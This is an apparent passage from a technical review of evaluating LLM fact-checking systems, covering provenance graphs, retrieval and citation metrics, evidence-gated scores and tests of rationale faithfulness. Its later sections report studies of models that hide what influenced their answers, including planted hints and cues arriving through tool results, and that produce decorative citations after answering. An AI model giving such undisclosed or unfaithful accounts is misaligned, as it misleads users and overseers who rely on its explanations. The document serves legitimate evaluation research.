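For some purposes an evaluator needs only the part of the graph about evidence, a view Wang and colleagues call evidence tracing. It keeps only the Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive edges. It also adds a candidate link where content from a passage may have reached a claim but nobody has judged whether that content supports the claim. Two different runs can produce the same evidence view, so it can't replace the full graph.

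### What existing benchmarks cover

Wang and colleagues developed these definitions for a survey of research on evidence tracing. They began with 15 established works on topics such as provenance, information security, tool safety and agent memory, then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new that met their criteria. They ended up with 71 works: 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and 3 standards or specifications.

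The survey catalogues the benchmarks among these works in 25 entries. None tests the whole provenance chain, from evidence and tool outputs through memory and intermediate claims to the final answer, its effects outside the system and the repair of any damage. Benchmarks for retrieval systems label evidence but release no tool calls. Security benchmarks include tool calls and attacks but don't label which evidence supports which claim. Closing the gap requires labels for the relations between steps in the chain and runs that other researchers can replay, which more tasks of the same kinds wouldn't provide.

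The finding matters less for systems like the invented fact-checker, which has no long-term memory and changes nothing outside itself. Its developers could learn much of what they need from a benchmark that covered only retrieval, intermediate claims and verdicts. That benchmark would still need labelled relations, and no group of benchmarks in the catalogue reached the survey's top rating for those.

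The survey reports several limits. Its collection depends on the 15 starting works and isn't exhaustive, so a suitable benchmark may exist outside it. The survey team screened and coded the works themselves, with no independent second coder and no measure of agreement, and didn't count the works they rejected. The preprints are concentrated in security enforcement and agent monitoring, which makes conclusions about those areas less certain.

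Scoring a provenance graph is also an unsolved problem. The survey proposes four measures, but none has an agreed definition yet:

- Trace completeness is the share of what happened that the trace contains. Its reference has to come from a test run in which separate software records everything.
- Dependency coverage is the share of real Trigger and Depend-on edges that the graph contains.
- Temporal consistency concerns impossible or improper sequences, such as a system using a note after new information had invalidated it. An evaluator can count these from the graph alone.
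- Provenance accuracy is the degree to which the recorded relations are correct.

Provenance accuracy has the same problem as accuracy against a single gold label, because one run can have several defensible graphs. For example, annotators may disagree about whether a passage the model read but didn't need counts as a dependency. The survey suggests accepting any graph from a set of defensible ones, as set-valued accuracy does for labels, or scoring edges separately and giving disputed edges less weight.

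### What PROV and OpenTelemetry standardise

Developers can base part of the format on PROV-DM, a general model for describing where things came from, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. It includes entities (such as a document), activities (such as a search) and agents (the people or programs responsible), and standardises relations between them, including use, generation, derivation, revision and invalidation.

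Wang and colleagues take Use, Generate and Derive from PROV unchanged. They give Depend-on, Trigger, Update and Invalidate stricter meanings than the nearest PROV relations. In PROV, for instance, an activity that used ten passages has the same relation to all ten, even if only one affected the result. Support and Contradict have no PROV equivalent, because PROV describes how things came about and doesn't compare their content.

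OpenTelemetry standardises the monitoring of software whose parts run on different machines. It represents a run as a trace made up of spans, each a timed operation. For the Arden claim, the spans could show that the search came before the verdict call, how long each took and whether either failed. This helps a team find a slow or broken step, but they don't show whether a passage supported the verdict.

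According to the survey, neither standard fully captures generated claims, the reasons for tool calls, stored memories or messages between agents. Teams can use both as a base, but they have to define the missing parts themselves, so two teams' records may be hard to compare.

### Lineage for generated data

The fact-checker also labels new claims to train a smaller model, and the record of what produced each label has to stay with it in the training set. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) defines data provenance, also called data lineage, as metadata about how data came into being. The paper includes a record from a chemistry workflow that identifies the task and its workflow, and lists the values the task used and generated, its start and end times, the computer it ran on and its final status.

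A generated training example needs a similar record. It should identify the source document and its version, the model and its settings, and the exact prompt. It should also include the result of every automatic check and any human correction. If a second model rewrites the example, the record should keep the original version and identify both models so that developers can tell which one introduced an error.

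Suppose the fact-checker labels 10,000 new claims, and the developers later find that the prompt for 1,500 of them left out the rule on out-of-date claims. With lineage, they can relabel just those 1,500 and retrain the smaller model, instead of having to recheck all 10,000.

Lineage also helps keep the test set independent of the training data. It can show that a test claim and a training example came from the same document, or that one model labelled both sets. Such a link can make the evaluation circular, as in Vasquez's study, and an evaluator who sees only the labels can't detect it.

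### Storage, privacy and unverified logs

Full traces take up space, much of it for passages that appear in many runs. Developers can store each version of a passage once and refer to it from each trace that uses it. Recording can also slow the system down. To limit this, Souza and colleagues hold messages in memory and send them in batches to a database outside the main computing job.

Rerunning a model can cost more than storing records. Testing the influence of three passages on each of 1,000 verdicts takes 3,000 extra model calls, or 15,000 if each test is run five times. Running each test five times on a random sample of 200 verdicts takes only 3,000. How detailed the records should be depends on the risk. For a low-risk system that answers from documents, Wang and colleagues suggest that links between claims and evidence, added after the run, may be enough. An agent that can send emails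 or change a database may need a record, before each tool call runs, of where each of the call's arguments came from.

Traces can contain personal data, confidential documents and passwords. Wang and colleagues recommend storing less, limiting access, anonymising and encrypting records, and setting deletion dates. These protections can conflict with evaluation, because a reviewer may need the deleted or hidden material to check a verdict.

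None of the monitoring and provenance systems in the survey is reported to protect its logs from later changes, so anyone who uses a log must trust its operator not to have edited, shortened or reordered it. This is acceptable when developers debug their own system, but it is a serious weakness when a regulator or customer relies on the developer's log, especially if the log might show that an agent cheated.

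One possible remedy is to sign a compact summary of the graph's nodes, edges and order, so that an outsider could detect deletions and reordering without seeing the private contents. The signed record could still contain wrong judgements, such as a reviewer marking the Ardenville article as support for the Arden verdict when it isn't.

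## Scoring retrieved evidence and citations

A reviewer could compare the passages, verdict and rationale in the Arden example by hand. To check 1,000 claims, an evaluator needs separate scores for whether the retriever found the necessary evidence, whether the answer used it, and whether each citation supports its statement. The Arden run fails only the second check, because its verdict depended on the Ardenville article.

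### Whether the retriever found the evidence

Recall at k is the share of relevant passages that appear among the retriever's first k results:

Recall@k = (relevant passages in the first k results) / (all relevant passages)

Suppose the claim is "Arden's public library is older than Ardenville's". Annotators labelled three passages as relevant: an Arden history page that says the library opened in 1931, an article that gives 2024 for Ardenville's, and a regional guide that says Arden's is older. The retriever ranks the Ardenville article first and the Arden page fourth, and misses the guide. Recall@3 is 1/3 and recall@5 is 2/3.

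Which retriever scores better can depend on k, the number of top results counted. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared retrievers on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with 5,183 abstracts to search. AIC CTU, a system that won a 2025 fact-checking contest, found 73% of the relevant abstracts in its first five results. TF-IDF, a simple method that compares words and gives rare ones more weight, found 22%. In the first 20 results, TF-IDF found 81% and AIC CTU found 75%. Evaluators should therefore set k to the number of passages the verdict writer reads.

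Recall doesn't show whether the passages are enough to settle the claim. For that, annotators list every set of passages that would be enough, and evidence sufficiency is a yes-or-no test of whether the retriever found at least one complete set. Pavlíček and colleagues write it as

C = 1 if some gold set G is contained in P, otherwise 0

where P is the set of retrieved passages. The library claim has two gold sets. One contains the Arden page and the Ardenville article, and the other contains only the regional guide. The retriever's first five results pass. A retriever that found only the guide would also pass, with a recall of 1/3. One that found only the Arden page would have the same recall and fail.

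The result also depends on what counts as finding a source. For web evidence, Pavlíček and colleagues could check only whether the system had retrieved some passage from each cited page, which doesn't show that it was the right passage. Only 39 of the 99 claims had every cited page in the collection, so the system could not pass even this looser test on the rest.

### Relevant passages that nobody labelled

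Recall and sufficiency both depend on annotators having found all the relevant passages, which they rarely do. Brehme, Ströhle and Breu (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in RAG Systems*, point out that dataset builders usually label the documents they used to write a question and don't check the others. A retriever that finds an equally good unlabelled source gets no credit.

In the first contest on the FEVER dataset, entrants' systems found evidence that was missing from the test set. The organisers had annotators examine this evidence and added it to the test set (*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, 2018). Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, avoids the problem of missing evidence by generating documents from a database of known facts, though a good score on such documents doesn't guarantee good results on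 real ones.

An LLM can also judge the relevance of each passage. This is hardest for multi-hop questions, which require facts from several passages. For example, an article about Ardenville's opening date looks irrelevant to the age of Arden's library unless the judge reads it alongside the Arden page.

Brehme and colleagues tested three ways of judging relevance on two multi-hop datasets, HotPotQA and MuSiQue, with 600 relevant and 600 irrelevant passages from each. In the indirect method, the LLM tries to answer the question from one passage alone, and the passage counts as relevant if the answer is right. In the direct method, the LLM sees the question, the correct answer and one passage, and decides whether the passage is relevant. The researchers' own method, CARE, also shows the LLM the other retrieved passages. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the methods recognised these shares of the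 relevant passages:

| Method | HotPotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 32% | 26% |
| Direct | 54% | 41% |
| CARE | 76% | 52% |

Under every method, at least 84% of the HotPotQA passages that GPT-4.1 called relevant were relevant, so its main fault was missing relevant passages. An evaluator who relied on it would underrate the retriever. Showing the other passages didn't help every model. With CARE, the small Llama 3.1 8B recognised 91% of the relevant passages, but only 62% of those it accepted were relevant, and its accuracy was lower than with the direct method.

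Some of the apparent misses on HotPotQA may be correct judgments. Roig cites research showing that a single reasoning step is enough to answer nearly 61% of HotPotQA's multi-hop questions, so a passage labelled "relevant" may be unnecessary. MuSiQue was designed to prevent such shortcuts, so its lower figures are probably a better guide to how LLM judges do on questions that need two passages.

### Whether the answer used the evidence

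A system can have all the evidence it needs and still get the verdict wrong. Pavlíček and colleagues first tested their fact-checker on small collections that contained only evidence from the annotations. One search retrieved a complete gold set for 226 of the 228 claims that had one. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims whose gold label was "supported" or "refuted", even though the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model abstained on 15 of those 33, and validation rules overturned its definite verdict on the other 18. When they switched to the full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, depending on the dataset.

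A system can also get the verdict right without using the evidence, by remembering the answer from training or guessing the most common label. Usmanova and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B judged 64.0% of AVeriTeC claims correctly without any evidence and 70.8% with retrieved passages. "Refuted" is the gold label for 57% to 67% of claims, depending on the part of the dataset, so a program that always gave that answer would do about as well as the model without evidence.

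The researchers also replaced the retrieved passages with the gold evidence, which raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points across two Llama models and four datasets. Evaluators can run the same two tests on their own system. A small gain from retrieved passages and a large gain from gold evidence suggest that the retriever is the weak part.

An LLM can answer correctly from memory and still give a convincing citation. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* that some systems in their contest had an LLM write an answer first and then looked for a document to match it. Such a citation is decorative, because the document played no part in producing the answer.

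Evaluators can check whether a system answers from memory by testing it on claims made after its model's training data ends. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, did this for a contest on claims that combine text and images. They split the test claims at January 2025, when the training data ends for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used in the winning system. That system scored 0.53 on the 330 older claims and 0.73 on the 22 newer ones, and most other systems also did better on the newer claims.

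We'd expect the opposite if the systems relied mainly on memory. The result is weak evidence, though, because 22 claims give a margin of about ±0.19 and other teams used models with different training data. The organisers suggest that evidence about recent events is easier to find, which could hide an advantage from memory on the older claims.

### Whether each citation supports its statement

Evaluators score citations with two measures:

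Citation recall = (statements that their cited passages fully support) / (all statements)

Citation precision = (citations that help support their statement) / (all citations)

These definitions follow ALCE, a 2023 benchmark for answers with citations. If a statement has several citations, ALCE scores recall on the cited passages together. For precision, it counts a citation as useless if the passage can't support the statement alone and the other passages support the statement just as well without it.

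Suppose the rationale for the library claim makes three statements:

- Arden's library opened in 1931. It cites the Arden page, which gives this date.
- Ardenville's library opened in 2024. It cites the Ardenville article, which gives this date, and an irrelevant newspaper report.
- Arden's library is the busiest in the region. It cites the Arden page, which has no visitor figures.

The cited passages support two of the three statements, so citation recall is 0.67. Two of the four citations help support a statement, so citation precision is 0.50. If the rationale contained only the statement about 1931, both scores would be 1.00, but one date can't show which library is older. Citation scores therefore don't replace the sufficiency test.

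Automatic citation checks can fail on long documents. Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared answers with their cited documents using an entailment model, which classifies whether one text follows from another. For most teams, the model classified about 80% of answers as neither following from the document nor contradicting it. The researchers then read 20 answers from each of the four best systems, choosing only answers the model had not classified as supported. The documents in fact supported 68 of these 80 answers (20, 19, 17 and 12 for the four systems). Document length is one likely reason for the errors, since one team's documents averaged more than 4,000 words, while the texts in a standard entailment dataset average about 50.

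### Splitting an answer into atomic statements

A sentence can mix supported and unsupported facts, so many evaluators score smaller units. An atomic statement makes one claim that a reader can check separately. Scoring has three steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic statements, replacing words such as "it" with the name of the thing they refer to.
2. Compare each statement with the passages and decide whether they support it.
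3. Combine the decisions into a score.

One example is the sentence "Arden's library, which opened in 1931, is older than Ardenville's, which opened in 2024 and is the largest in the county." It contains four atomic statements: the two dates, the comparison and the claim about size. The passages support all but the last, so the score is 3/4. Scoring the whole sentence as right or wrong would give it 0.

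FActScore, a 2023 method, popularised scoring long answers by the share of their atomic facts that a trusted source supports. This is a kind of precision, so an answer that states just one fact can get a perfect score if the source supports it.

*Ev2R* (2024) applies the idea to retrieved evidence and adds recall. An LLM splits the retrieved evidence and the annotators' reference evidence into atomic facts, then compares them in both directions:

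Precision = (retrieved facts that the reference supports) / (all retrieved facts)

Recall = (reference facts that the retrieved evidence supports) / (all reference facts)

If the reference contains four facts and the retrieved evidence supports three of them, recall is 0.75, however much else the system retrieved.

RAGChecker (2024) compares atomic statements from the model's answer and a reference answer with the retrieved passages. When the model's answer lacks a fact from the reference, the retriever missed it if the passages lack it too; otherwise, the model left it out. As Roig notes, RAGChecker still relies on an LLM to decide whether a text supports a statement.

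The retrieval-augmented generation track at TREC, NIST's series of search evaluations, scores answers against a list of facts that a good answer should contain. People or LLMs write these "nuggets", label each one "vital" or "okay", and judge whether an answer covers it fully, partly or not at all. If an answer fully covers two of four vital nuggets and partly covers a third, its strict score is 2/4, or 0.50. Giving half credit for partial coverage raises the score to 2.5/4, or 0.625.

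The score also depends on how evaluators average the results. Suppose one answer has 2 supported statements out of 2 and another has 5 out of 10. Averaging the two answers' scores gives 0.75, but pooling the statements gives 7/12, or 0.58. Averaging by answer gives each user's question equal weight, while pooling gives more weight to answers with more statements.

### The evidence-gated score

The evidence-gated score is the share of claims with both a correct verdict and sufficient evidence. The invented fact-checker gives correct verdicts on 920 of 1,000 claims, and 736 of those also have sufficient evidence, so its evidence-gated score is 73.6%. The other 184 correct verdicts may come from memory, a guess, incomplete evidence or good evidence that nobody labelled.

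Separate averages for accuracy and evidence can't replace the evidence-gated score, which is the share of claims with both a correct verdict and sufficient evidence. *Toward Verifiable Misinformation Detection* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its fact-checking agent had an accuracy of 89.7% on one dataset and that an LLM gave the agent's evidence an average relevance of 0.68. These figures don't show how often a correct verdict came with relevant evidence. If a system has an accuracy of 92% and sufficient evidence for 80% of claims, its evidence-gated score could be anywhere from 72% to 80%.

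*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) made scoring labels and evidence together common in fact-checking. Its best system labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also had to supply the correct evidence. Under the FEVER score, a system can submit up to five sentences, which must include a complete gold set of evidence. Claims labelled "not enough information" have no gold evidence, so only the label counts. *FEVEROUS* (2021), which added evidence from tables, kept the requirement for a complete set. It doesn't penalise extra evidence, because some of it may be relevant but unlabelled.

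Exact matching doesn't work for AVeriTeC because different web pages can settle the same claim. Its annotators wrote the evidence as questions and answers, and the scoring rules measure how much of that evidence a system recovers.

| Contest | Evidence needed for a correct verdict to count | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC 2024 | Word-overlap score of at least 0.25 | 63% |
| AVeriTeC 2025 | Ev2R recall above 0.5 | 33.17% |
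| AVerImaTeC 2026 (text and images) | Evidence recall of at least 0.3 | 54.55% |

The 2024 contest paired each system's questions and answers with the reference ones and used METEOR, a word-matching score, to measure their overlap. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.005 between this score and human ratings of how well the evidence covered the reference. In one case, evidence with different numbers from the reference got a high score because the wording was similar. Submitting two extra copies of each question raised the baseline system's evidence score by 2 points.

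Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, replaced METEOR with Ev2R. This is the current rule for AVeriTeC's text claims:

AVeriTeC score = (claims with the correct verdict and evidence recall above 0.5) / (all claims)

For a claim with four reference facts, the evidence has to cover at least three. Only the first ten questions are scored, so systems can't keep raising their scores by submitting more evidence. The correlation with human ratings of coverage rose to 0.40.

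The best score fell from 63% to 33.17% in the 2025 contest, which used new claims and a different evidence rule, and allowed only open-weight models that could run on one graphics processor in about a minute per claim. Because of these changes, the fall doesn't mean that fact-checking systems got worse. The 2026 contest allowed closed models and had a lower threshold, so its 54.55% isn't comparable with either figure.

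The winning team's paper, *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), scores the top five 2025 systems under both the old and new evidence rules, which isolates the effect of the rule change. EFC had the highest score under the old rule, 0.49, but the lowest under the new one, 0.20. AIC CTU went from fourth to first, although its score fell from 0.41 to 0.33. Yellow Flash was the only system whose score rose, from 0.16 to 0.25.

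Usmanova and colleagues tested two of these systems in 2026 but used the old word-overlap rule. Yellow Flash, which they call SANCTUARY, scored 70.9% for accuracy on AVeriTeC but 22.0% on the evidence-gated measure. AIC CTU's score fell much less, from 60.6% to 53.6%. The old rule seems to underrate Yellow Flash's evidence, so much of its 49-point fall may come from how that evidence is worded.

Another reason for caution about these figures is that the paper reports an evidence-gated score of 46.0% but an accuracy of 37.0% for SANCTUARY on ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media. The evidence-gated score can't exceed accuracy on the same verdicts, so either the two figures cover different cases or at least one is wrong.

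The newer scorers are still imperfect. In the 2026 contest, the correlation between automatic scores and human ratings of coverage was 0.31, compared with 0.50 between two human raters. For the winning team, HUMANE, the correlation between automatic scores and human ratings was only 0.06. HUMANE submitted only text, while some of the reference evidence included images that the raters often considered unnecessary. The top two scores, 0.5455 and 0.5369, differ by three of the 352 test claims, too few to say which system is better.

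Good evidence can also differ from the reference. In the 2025 contest, human raters found about 79% of the evidence samples mostly or very relevant, but 18% covered none of the reference evidence. For the invented fact-checker, reviewers should examine a sample of the 184 correct verdicts without sufficient evidence. If half of the 184 had good unlabelled evidence, the evidence-gated score would rise from 73.6% to 82.8%.

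### Evidence published after the claim

A system can get both the verdict and the evidence right by finding an article that already fact-checks the claim. Its score is then weak evidence of how it would handle a claim that nobody has checked. AVeriTeC therefore tried to limit the evidence to documents available before the claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues later discovered that their 2024 collection included fact-checking articles about some of the test claims, and they released a corrected version.

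For the 2026 contest, Cao and colleagues restricted searches by date and excluded fact-checking websites. These restrictions don't remove what a model learned about a claim in training. Publication dates can also be misleading, because an old page may contain a recent update.

Evaluators of the invented fact-checker can compare the publication dates in its traces with the date of each claim. If 36 of the 736 claims had sufficient evidence only because of later articles, the evidence-gated score for checking new claims would be 70.0%. Excluding later articles makes sense if the product is for newsrooms that check claims as they appear. For readers who ask about old rumours, an existing fact-check may be the best source, and the test should include it.

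## Scoring the rationale

The evidence-gated score doesn't cover the rationale, so a system that finds the right passages and reaches the right verdict can score well even if it explains the verdict badly. Evaluators first have to decide what they want from a rationale, because a convincing one may be wrong, and a correct one may be unrelated to how the model reached its verdict.

### Plausible, valid and faithful rationales

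A rationale is plausible if a reader finds it coherent and convincing. It is valid if its steps are true and support the verdict, and faithful if it reflects what led the model to that verdict. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations to a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates validity from faithfulness and treats validity as the better evidence of reasoning ability.

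A rationale can have any one of these properties without the other two. The invented system correctly rejected the claim "Arden has no public library", but only because it mistook the library in Ardenville for one in Arden. Suppose it had given one of these rationales:

| Rationale | Plausible | Valid | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The 2019 newspaper report says that Arden's library reopened after repairs, so the town has one." | Yes | No, the report says only that the library is closed | No, the verdict came from the Ardenville article |
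| "Hours on p. 1 imply existence; negation fails." | No, it is too cryptic to convince most readers | Yes, the town's page gives the library's current hours | No, the verdict came from the Ardenville article |
| "Ardenville has a new public library, so Arden has one." | No, a reader can see that the names differ | No, they are different towns | Yes |

The rationale it actually gave, which cites the town's page, is plausible and valid but unfaithful.

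Real models also give plausible rationales that aren't valid. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares how a small and a large Qwen model answer one medical exam question. Both explanations are fluent, confident and about equally long, but they differ on one anatomical fact that decides the answer, and one model gets it wrong.

Researchers use "faithful" in different senses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the word can also mean that a text sticks to its source. In *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues, 2025), human raters and GPT-4 gave explanations of sentiment labels a "faithfulness" score of 0 or 1. Raters who only read an explanation can't see what led the model to its label, so their scores are better evidence of plausibility or validity.

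### Checking each step against the evidence

To measure validity, a reviewer first splits the rationale into steps and compares each factual step with the stored passages, as when scoring atomic statements. The reviewer then checks whether each inference follows from the steps before it and whether the steps together support the verdict. The rationale passes only if it has no false step and supports the verdict.

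A rationale can support its verdict and still contain false steps. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had large models explain why an image would or wouldn't persuade viewers. In samples of these explanations, 98% to 100% supported the label, but only 80% to 86% matched what the image showed. The models already had the correct label when they wrote, which makes it easy to produce an explanation that supports it. The invented fact-checker has the same weakness, because it writes its rationale in a separate call that starts from the verdict.

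Software can check the steps of a rationale when they are formal. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to name the equations that justify each step of a proof. In most of their errors, the models correctly judged a step to be valid but cited the wrong equations. Some models also applied equations in a direction that the instructions prohibited. The researchers gave these answers full credit because they were logically correct. Other evaluators might not, so the scoring rules need to cover such cases.

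LLMs can check many rationales quickly, but *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found that an LLM can recognize reasoning as invalid and still accept it because the final answer is correct.

### Changing the input that the rationale cites

Nobody can observe directly what led a model to its verdict, so evaluators rely on indirect tests of faithfulness. These tests can give conflicting results across tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). One such test builds on the reruns that showed which passage influenced the Arden verdict. Evaluators delete or alter the item that the rationale cites and measure how much this changes how often the system gives its original verdict. As a control, they do the same with an item that the rationale doesn't mention. If the rationale is faithful, changing the cited item should usually have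 a larger effect.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. When explaining some code, Google's model Gemma 3 27B gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. An investigating agent proposed that the parameter names "max" and "min" had caused the error, so it renamed them "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic. The error rate fell from 26 in 30 responses to 1 in 30. Here the agent supplied the explanation, but the same test works on reasons that a model gives for its own answers.

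The researchers treat an edit as affecting a behaviour if it changes the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not affecting it if the change is 15 points or less. They exclude edits that fall in between.

Deletion can miss an influence when the evidence is redundant. If two pages both show that Arden has a library, the verdict may stay the same when either page is deleted, even though the model used both. Evaluators can delete the two pages together, or measure the probability the model assigns to its verdict, not just the label. Lee and colleagues edited images to weaken the evidence that a rationale cited, and passed the rationale if the probability of the model's label fell at all. This test can detect a weak influence, but it treats a tiny fall the same as a large one.

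Their results also show that a rationale can improve in one respect and get worse in another. After training on explanations from larger models, small models wrote rationales that matched the image 79.3% of the time on average, up from 61.5%, but their labels became less sensitive to the evidence cited in the rationales.

Evaluators can avoid redundancy by changing the input so that the correct verdict changes too. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) did this with puns such as "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which plays on "drag on". Replacing "dragon" with "brag gone" ruins the pun. GPT-4o recognised only 33% of such altered sentences as non-puns. Yet when the models tested correctly identified real puns, most could name the right pair of words. They could give a valid reason for a label that seems to have depended largely on the form of the sentence. The models date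 from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Planting a hint

Changing a cited item tests only the reasons that a rationale gives. To find out whether it leaves one out, evaluators add an influence of their own:

1. Record the system's answer to a question.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the system switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those rationales say that the hint affected the answer.

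Suppose the developers of the fact-checker take 200 claims that it called false and add "Editor's note: this claim is true" to a retrieved passage. The verdict changes to "true" for 50 claims, and 30 of the 50 rationales include the note among the reasons for the verdict. The disclosure rate is 30/50, or 60%. The rate of undisclosed influence is 20/200, or 10%. A system can lower the second rate just by following fewer such notes, so evaluators should report both.

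The test measures faithfulness only with respect to the hint. A rationale that mentions the hint can still omit other factors that influenced the answer, and its argument may still be invalid.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues and summarises a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 reasoning models, which write a chain of thought, a text that works through the problem, before they answer. The models all had downloadable weights, and the test used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs that included one. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

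These rates depend on the method used to judge whether a rationale discloses the hint. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The choice of text to score matters more. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. If users see only the final answer, evaluators should score that text.

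An influence can also reach a model through a tool, as the editor's note does. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. They counted a preference as disclosed only if the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to it, not if it only mentioned the preference.

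All 15 open-weight models disclosed less when the same text came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. A second AI judge detected more disclosure in every model, but the main pattern held. This is especially relevant to fact-checking systems, which get most of their evidence from tools.

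As models improve, they may ignore planted hints more often, which leaves hint tests with few cases to score. Good results on these tests also may not carry over to ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method from another 2026 study that raised scores by 35 percentage points on a hint test but by only 2 on a more general set of questions.

### Predicting the model's other answers

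A faithful rationale should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. If the fact-checker says that it relied on the town's official page, a reader would expect the verdict to change if that page said that the library had closed for good. To test this, evaluators compare predictions made with and without the rationale:

1. Show a reader a question and the model's answer, then ask how the model would answer a slightly different question.
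2. Ask again after showing the model's rationale.
3. Put the second question to the model and score both predictions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the benefit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

Normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with rationale − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers predict 70% of answers correctly without the rationale and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 0.30. A gain of 1 means readers predicted every answer correctly with the rationale, and a negative gain means they predicted fewer correctly with it than without it.

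The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two questions in a pair usually differed in only one or two details. Five LLMs, some of them among the 18, served as the readers. Every model's explanations helped the readers, with gains between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that they contain some information about the model's own decision process.

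Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers made the wrong prediction. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The model answered each version only once, so the reversal may be partly due to chance, although Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

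Newer models have replaced all three. The 2025–2026 results suggest that leading models' explanations contain useful information about what drove their answers, but users can't rely on these explanations to disclose every influence. The percentages from different studies aren't comparable, because a hint test measures whether a model reports one known influence, while a prediction test measures how useful the explanation is overall.

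Examining a model's internal activity hasn't yet provided an easy alternative. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three tools for interpreting that activity, but none helped it predict how edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour.

### Correct answers with bad reasons

Several studies have measured how often a correct answer comes with a bad rationale. Their results differ widely, partly because they score different properties.

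*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) is a study of 10,734 reasoning traces from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on questions about mathematics, science and facts that require several sources. Three LLMs scored each step as 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. Advani called a trace flawed if its average step score was below 0.8. By this rule, 50% of Mistral's correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 55% of Llama's and 69% of Qwen's.

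In Advani's example of the problem, a model has to find 15% of 80. It multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The answer is correct only because two errors cancel out. The model should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16.

The score measures validity, but whether a trace counts as flawed depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, a two-step trace with one partly flawed step averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a five-step trace with one completely wrong step averages 0.80 and passes. Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 and judged 0.8 the best balance between catching flaws and avoiding false alarms, so the 50–69% range applies only to that threshold. The three LLM graders agreed fairly well, but that doesn't show they were right. The study is good evidence that small models often reach correct answers through faulty steps, but the exact rate is uncertain and may not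 apply to larger models.

In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) found that a stronger model gave much better reasons. They showed models 4,618 definitions from an international standard, along with a falsified version of each, and asked whether each definition was correct. For each model, people then read the explanations for 50 correct answers about true definitions and 50 about falsified ones. An explanation passed if it was accurate and identified the right issue, with no numerical threshold.

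GPT-5.2 with reasoning passed in all 100 cases, so its true failure rate is probably below about 3%. Without reasoning, it passed in 84% of cases for true definitions and 88% for falsified ones. Claude Opus 4.6 passed in 80% and 88%, respectively. GPT-5.2's higher pass rate with reasoning suggests that reasoning improved its explanations. The contrast with Advani's results is harder to interpret because the models, tasks and passing rules all differ.

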